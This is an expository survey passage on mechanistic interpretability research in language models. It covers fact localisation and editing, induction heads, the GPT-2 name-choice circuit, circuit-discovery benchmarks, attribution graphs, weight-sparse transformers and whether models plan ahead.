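Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits generalized best, on average, when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this match holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the best layers to edit should differ too.

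They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a successor method usually edit, yet editing worked anyway. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

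| Known about the edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, which left more variation to predict. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. A check on GPT-2 XL agreed with the main result.

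Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, but that need not be the best place to change the weights. An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Tracing did help to pick out the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing seems to be informative about the typical fact but nearly useless for choosing which layer to edit for a particular one.

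### How an edit can work in the wrong place

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer a more specific explanation, which is that an edit can switch on a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. They show this with a finer kind of patching that changes an activation along only one direction.

Suppose an MLP activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but is normally zero. "The Eiffel Tower is in" gives *a* = (1, 0) and "The Colosseum is in" gives *b* = (−1, 0). Patching *b* along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives:

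$$b + \big(v \cdot a - v \cdot b\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 for both prompts, and the answer may change to "Paris". Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. The same thing can happen in GPT-2 XL, where an MLP layer turns 6,400 neuron activations into 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output.

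Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for real facts. Patching along them often changed the model's answer, but patching the entire MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is roughly equivalent to a change along one direction. So ROME can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. This counts against using a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, but much less against causal tracing, which restores whole activations.

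Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about a different behavior, truthfulness, in the model Alpaca-7B. They searched for the best edit to 16 attention heads that a probe had picked out, and that edit worked about as well as retraining the whole model. The best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on its own.

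Location may still matter for edits that have to last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that many methods find the components that turn a fact into an answer, while the fact enters the residual stream earlier. Edits to the later components can fail when the question is in a different format, and a little retraining can undo them. Edits made where the fact enters were more robust. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit took effect, so their result and this one can both be right.

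### Recall in three stages

A fact may also be hard to locate because recalling it takes several steps in different parts of the network. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts each on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They describe three stages:

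1. **The model gathers facts about the subject.** At the subject's last token, the early MLP layers add many related concepts to the residual stream. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject in the upper layers. Switching off ten early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.
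2. **The question reaches the last token.** Attention carries the relation, here "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. **Attention extracts the answer.** Heads in the upper layers read the subject's position and copy out the fact that fits the question.

Evidence for the order in which information reaches the last token comes from blocking attention. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL, nine layers at a time, by setting the attention scores from the last token to chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers.

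Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that can be read from the subject's position, so extraction involves more than copying the top word. In 68% of the prompts to GPT-2 XL, the answer was then the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. In about 30% of these extractions, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so some factual knowledge seems to be stored in the attention heads rather than the MLP layers. These figures rely on a readout like the logit lens, which is less reliable in early layers.

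On this account, the model produces "Seattle" because early MLP layers add facts about the Space Needle and later heads select one. Editing either the layers or the heads could change the answer, which fits what Hase and colleagues found.

### One neuron or thousands?

Even within one layer, a fact may not have a neuron of its own. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the knowledge-neuron method on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The method kept picking the same neurons for different facts, and eight of them appeared in at least 16 of 20 prompts. Switching off the top 20 neurons for a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. These neurons seem to adjust predictions in general, mostly toward common words such as "the".

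Balogh concludes that knowledge is spread over the last layer's other 3,040 or so neurons. His evidence for that is weaker, because those neurons together put the right answer in the top ten for only 11% of 160 facts. Most of the facts had probably arrived from earlier layers through attention. Meng, Geva and their colleagues also wouldn't look for them in the last layer.

Superposition is a general reason to expect facts to overlap. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) assumes that a model recalls a fact only if its signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference of other facts. This fits the finding that recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in training, but other explanations do too. In small transformers trained on invented facts, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that each subject's embedding held all its facts at once, and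 the MLP only selected the one asked for. When the researchers replaced the facts and embeddings but froze the MLP, it still selected many of the new facts correctly.

The best evidence for single neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond consistently to one person or place across different prompts about it. For 99% of 200 well-known names, the top candidate was in the first six layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

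Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activation of many names, and turned on the neuron for one person or place. For questions the model could answer with the real name, its top five next tokens then included a correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they turned on the wrong neuron. For each name, they chose how strongly to turn on the neuron, which probably helped.

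These neurons identify a subject rather than store a particular fact. The Obama neuron affects questions about his wife as well as his birthplace, so it works more like an index entry. The facts it leads to could be spread over many other neurons. The effects were weaker in the other six models tested, none of which was a GPT model. Results from Qwen may not apply to GPT-2, because *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall depends mostly on early MLP layers in GPT-type models but more on attention in Qwen models.

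## Can a behaviour be traced step by step through the network?

Causal tracing can show that the middle layers of GPT-2 XL help produce "Seattle", but not how the parts work together to do so. Researchers try to explain this by finding a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces one behavior, and working out what each component passes on. The simplest well-known circuit in GPT models completes repeated phrases using only two attention heads.

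### Induction heads

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the token that followed it, without using any information about families.

The causal mask makes this harder than it sounds. The vector at the first "Aunt" can't contain the information that "Sally" comes next, because "Sally" is a later token. The circuit gets around this by storing the connection at "Sally" instead:

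1. At "Sally", a previous-token head copies information about the token before it, "Aunt", into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt". It therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises that token's logit.

The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. This works for any two tokens, even random ones, so the model doesn't have to memorize pairs. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

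Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning. They measured such learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

A more negative score means that earlier text improves the model's predictions more. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the improvement in the score also occurred. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads also continued a pattern when the earlier tokens were similar, but not identical, to the current ones.

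Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later provided some causal evidence by disabling induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. On language tasks, worked examples in the prompt almost stopped helping.

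Researchers still disagree about whether induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. In 12 models, learning from worked examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may be one reason the two are hard to separate. The studies also measure in-context learning differently, either as better prediction late in a text or as better accuracy after a few examples.

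Researchers understand more about how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions. Three of those dimensions accounted for an induction head appearing, and the time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

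### Why GPT-2 picks "Mary"

Induction heads also appear in the best-known GPT-2 circuit, in a role that their discoverers hadn't described. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task, called indirect object identification, can be solved by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. On such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

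Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out something like this procedure. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
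| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the names too, but lower their logits |
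| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The negative name movers may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, but that is a guess.

The team found these heads by working backward from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output with its value from the altered version, but only along routes that reach a chosen destination without passing through another head. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, those routes had contributed to it.

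Patching the direct paths to the logits revealed the name mover heads. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through the heads' value and output matrices and then through the unembedding matrix. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next step was to patch the routes into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. This revealed the S-inhibition heads. Their output contains two kinds of information: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. By patching in outputs from sentences with altered names or positions, the team could change one kind without the other. A simple formula fits the results well:

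$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here *p* is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, while *t* is 1 if the name information is intact, 0 if it is about an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. With both intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured difference was 3.55. With both reversed, it gives −3.30, and the measured difference was −3.16, so GPT-2 preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position information has more than twice the effect of name information. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly pass on where "John" is, rather than the word "John".

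That pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head that attends to "went" is usually expected to make "went" more likely as the next word. Here, the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate the first "John". The head's behaviour on repeated phrases was therefore not enough to predict its role in this sentence.

### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. On average, the full model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. The circuit alone gives a difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's.

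The 87% covers only the choice between the two names. The averages come from sentences with three names and the same grammar, so they still contain the information that a name should come next. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and the circuit doesn't explain how it divides the rest among other words. The team also left all the MLP layers in place. Disabling any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but the model failed the task when they disabled all the later ones at once.

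The backup name movers are a problem for the whole approach. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A researcher who ran only that experiment would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The team suspects this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

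Redundancy also means that a circuit can match the model's output and still be only part of the explanation. If a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit with one of them will perform perfectly. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit *C* and the model *M*, and compared the results:

$$\text{incompleteness} = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

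Here *F* is the average logit difference. The gap stayed small when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups, but it reached 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56, when they searched for the worst possible set. So the circuit must be missing something important. A reduced version with 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer to the full model's average score than the 26-head circuit did. However, removing random heads or whole groups from this version quickly showed that it was incomplete.

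The circuit still led to a correct prediction about when GPT-2 fails. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

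### Greater-than and the search for circuits by machine

Another GPT-2 small circuit depends more on MLP layers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. They found that attention heads bring the start year to the final position, where the last few MLP layers raise the probability of later years. Related tasks that involve larger numbers activated the same circuit, so it doesn't seem to be specific to prompts about wars.

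Finding such circuits by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of the job in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program, ACDC, treats GPT-2 small as a network of about 32,000 connections. This is more than the 9,504 pairs of heads counted earlier, because ACDC treats a head's query, key and value inputs separately and includes the MLP layers. The program then works backward from the output:

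1. Replace what one connection carries with its value from a contrasting prompt.
2. Measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
3. If the change is below a set threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise keep it.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. That is a good result for an automated search, but ACDC only returns a diagram. A person still has to choose the behavior, the prompts and the threshold, and then work out what each part does.

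Testing connections one at a time also takes at least one run of the model per connection. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once. If a connection carries *a* in the original prompt and *a′* in the contrasting one, then the effect on an output measure *m* is roughly:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

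The method needs only a few passes through the network, no matter how many connections there are. Like other simple gradient methods, it can be inaccurate for large changes. A refined version therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does.

### Do the scores depend on how parts are removed?

Testing a circuit involves changing the outputs of the parts outside it, which can be done in several ways. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Setting the output to zero also removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to the names. Setting it to its average, 10, removes only the information about which name is right. On a "Mary" prompt, replacing it with 9, the value from a "John" prompt, pushes the model toward the wrong answer. A circuit can do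 well under one of these tests and poorly under another. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, cites evidence that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of two search methods, so it evaluates circuits in six ways.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that tests every method in the same way. They define faithfulness so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

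$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The measure *m* is a logit difference, $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced, and replacement values come from contrasting prompts. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits of many sizes, where *k* is the share of the model's connections that a circuit keeps, and average the distance from a perfect score:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

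A CMD of 0 is best. These are some of the results for the task with two names:

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | .75 | .72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | .02 | .49 |
| Edge attribution patching, contrasting prompts | .03 | .15 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | .29 | .18 |
| Refined version, contrasting prompts | .03 | .02 |
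| Gradient estimates for whole components | .38 | .33 |

With contrasting prompts, edge attribution patching and its refined version do about as well as exact patching on GPT-2 and much better on Qwen. Exact patching is so slow that the team had to use fewer prompts for it, which may partly explain its poor result on Qwen. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, so it can miss backups like those in GPT-2.

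Edge attribution patching scores almost ten times worse on GPT-2 when it uses average values instead of contrasting prompts. Some of that gap arises because the benchmark uses contrasting prompts, which favors methods that do the same.

Three teams entered eight methods in a competition built on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that several entries reached a CMD of .02 on GPT-2 small, leaving little room for improvement. GPT-2 small is also of limited use for testing because it can do only one of the benchmark's four tasks. The best CMD in the report for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions was .18, from ordinary edge attribution patching.

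A method can have a low CMD without finding small circuits. The average gives equal weight to every size, so circuits with up to 3% of the connections make up only 3% of it. A method could fail completely at those sizes, be perfect at every larger one, and still score .03. In GPT-2 small, 3% of the connections is nearly 1,000, and ACDC's greater-than circuit had 68. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that circuits from edge attribution patching can be poor and fragile. One circuit for GPT-2, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of only .07 on such sentences and −.62 on sentences with three.

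The benchmark's other score is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The best entry scored 2.43 on GPT-2, meaning its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does. One likely reason is that they left out parts such as the negative name movers. Such circuits describe GPT-2's behaviour poorly, though they might be useful to someone who wants to improve the model.

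The more faithful of two circuits can also perform worse on new examples. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search method 30 times per task and found that this sometimes happened even between circuits of the same size from the same method. In one setting, the more faithful circuit in such pairs scored an average of 11.75 percentage points lower. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that most search methods don't guarantee that a circuit will stay faithful when the input changes even slightly, and it develops methods that do.

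### Circuits made of features

An attention head or MLP layer is a coarse unit. GPT-2's induction heads have several uses, and an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so researchers began to build circuits from the features that sparse autoencoders find.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) retraced the "Mary" circuit this way. The results largely matched the 26 heads but showed small differences between sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary", which Wang and colleagues had treated as the same. Other work with autoencoder features suggests that the "position" in the pointer may really be whether a name comes before or after "and".

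Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing steps through an MLP layer. A feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on the next feature is hard to calculate. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders instead. Whereas an autoencoder copies an activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large set, so it can stand in for the layer. The researchers trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small in more detail.

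Anthropic developed the idea into a tool for its own, much larger models. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer $\ell'$ and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Replacing every MLP layer in this way gives a "replacement model". On an 18-layer test model, the best version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

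A match rate of 50% is too low for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a special version for each prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns and scaling factors fixed and add an error term wherever the features fall short. The result produces exactly the original output by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The benefit is that the input to any feature *t* becomes a simple sum:

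$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows how much each feature contributes to others. If a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 is connected to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. If an error term contributes 1 more, the total is 3, and a third of the input to "Texas" is unexplained.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a shortcut. To test the graph, the researchers changed the original model's activations. Suppressing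 the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

### What an attribution graph misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

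The largest gap is attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended there. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find "Sally". A graph for "Mary" and "John" would probably have the same fault, because the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added attention to the graphs by scoring pairs of features, one at each end of an attention link. This helps, but the explanations are still complicated and often involve many heads at once.

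Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident wrong answer would normally leave those features out because they are off.

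Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts comes from features. The replacement score is stricter and counts only routes that run from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term. On the 18-layer model, completeness was .80 and replacement .61. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the scores were .78 and .37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) let layers share a limit on the number of active features, which raised replacement from .58 to .62 and completeness from .89 to .90 in its own tests.

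Even a graph without errors might describe the replacement model instead of the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, and the swap from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the graph that prompted it.

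Outsiders can now make such graphs themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws them for several popular open-weight models.

### Training a model to have small circuits

All of these methods try to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by training GPT-2-style models with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

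The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model performed much worse, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

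One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) and 9 connections:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector's output as a key to find the opening mark. It copies the other neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

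Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, to decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so in a very long list the average should shrink and the model should lose count. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability did lose count. This is a stronger test than repeating "Mary", because the failure follows from a detail of the mechanism that few people would have guessed.

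*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones are easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and hope at most to reach the level of GPT-3.

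Researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to one for single marks, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. This method might eventually be used to explain one important behavior of a large model, such as refusing requests, without explaining everything else.

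### From one token to a page

Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Induction heads appear in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and disabling them noticeably worsens the models' performance. Parallel routes to the same answer also seem to be common. Lindsey and colleagues found them in almost every prompt they examined, so the backup heads in GPT-2 small were probably not a quirk of that model.

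Particular circuits carry over less well to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the choice between two names, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name. The circuit of 26 heads is specific to one network. A researcher who wants the equivalent for GPT-4 would have to start again and would need access to its activations.

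The tasks are also much simpler than writing. Nearly all of the circuits above explain a choice between two tokens that a researcher picked in advance, in prompts built from templates. Ordinary text rarely offers such a clear contrast, because many continuations are acceptable and the researcher may not know which alternative the model nearly produced.

Tracing also takes a lot of work. With a good attribution graph, an experienced person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one token, and checking it takes longer. A page of 500 tokens would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or roughly 12 to 25 working weeks. If the success rate of a quarter held, this would give a satisfying account of about 125 tokens. Many of the others might not need one, but an important step could easily be among them. The small circuits of weight-sparse models are not much quicker to analyse, since Gao and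 colleagues spent about a day on each.

Explaining each of the 500 tokens separately would not explain the page, because each graph takes the words already written as given. A graph might show that an error came from an earlier mistaken word, but not why the model wrote that word. A researcher would have to connect the graphs and also follow any information that passes between positions inside the network without appearing in the text. An example is the rhyme words that Lindsey and colleagues found active before Claude began a line of verse.

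AI systems could do much of the reading and checking, as they already do for single neurons. This would save people time but might not make the circuits any simpler. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do difficult things in ways that have no simple description. A correct circuit could then be too large for anyone to understand.

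## Does a model that writes one token at a time plan ahead?

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model might add a second line about hunger that ends "like a starving rabbit". It could improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could settle on "rabbit" before it starts the line and choose the earlier words to lead there. If it plans like this, it writes "like" partly because of a word that isn't in the text yet. Attribution scores for "like" can't include "rabbit", so a token-by-token account of the line would miss part of the cause.

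The cause would still be an activation at an earlier position that represents "rabbit". A researcher has to find that activation and then show that the model uses it as a goal. The second step is much harder and causes most of the disagreement about planning.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training gives a model some reason to prepare for later tokens. What it computes at position *i* affects its prediction there and, through the stored keys and values, its predictions at every later position. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position *j*, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. Training follows the gradient:

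$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at hand. Those with *j* > *i* reward anything at position *i* that helps later.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons why an activation might contain information about later tokens. With "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps predict the next token, which happens to help with later tokens too. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

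A model's computation at one position can help it predict later tokens for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something because later positions will need it. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* separates the two by training "myopic" models, which leave out the gradient terms for how computation at position *i* affects the loss at a later position *j*. A myopic model can still read from earlier positions, but its training never rewards those positions for being useful to later ones. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

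The first experiment tested whether transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. In an artificial task, a two-layer model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number *x*, but with probability *p* it has to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The ordinary model learned the easy solution, which is to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the sine has no use at that position, and add up ten of them when a sum is required. With *p* = .3 its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance even with *p* = .01, when each has a 90% chance of never being needed.

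Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 small from scratch, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses only the current token | 5.33 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |

Earlier text lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so about 94% of the benefit remains without any pre-caching. Preparing for later tokens also seems to make the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary model's stored activations, and its loss was 3.26. So at the size of GPT-2 small, breadcrumbs explain most of what looks like foresight. But the passages were 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range plans.

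The gap grew with model size in EleutherAI's Pythia models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The experiments started from finished Pythia models and trained them further, so myopic training had to undo behavior that the models had already learned. The sizes of these gaps therefore can't be compared with GPT-2's, but the trend suggests that larger models pre-cache more.

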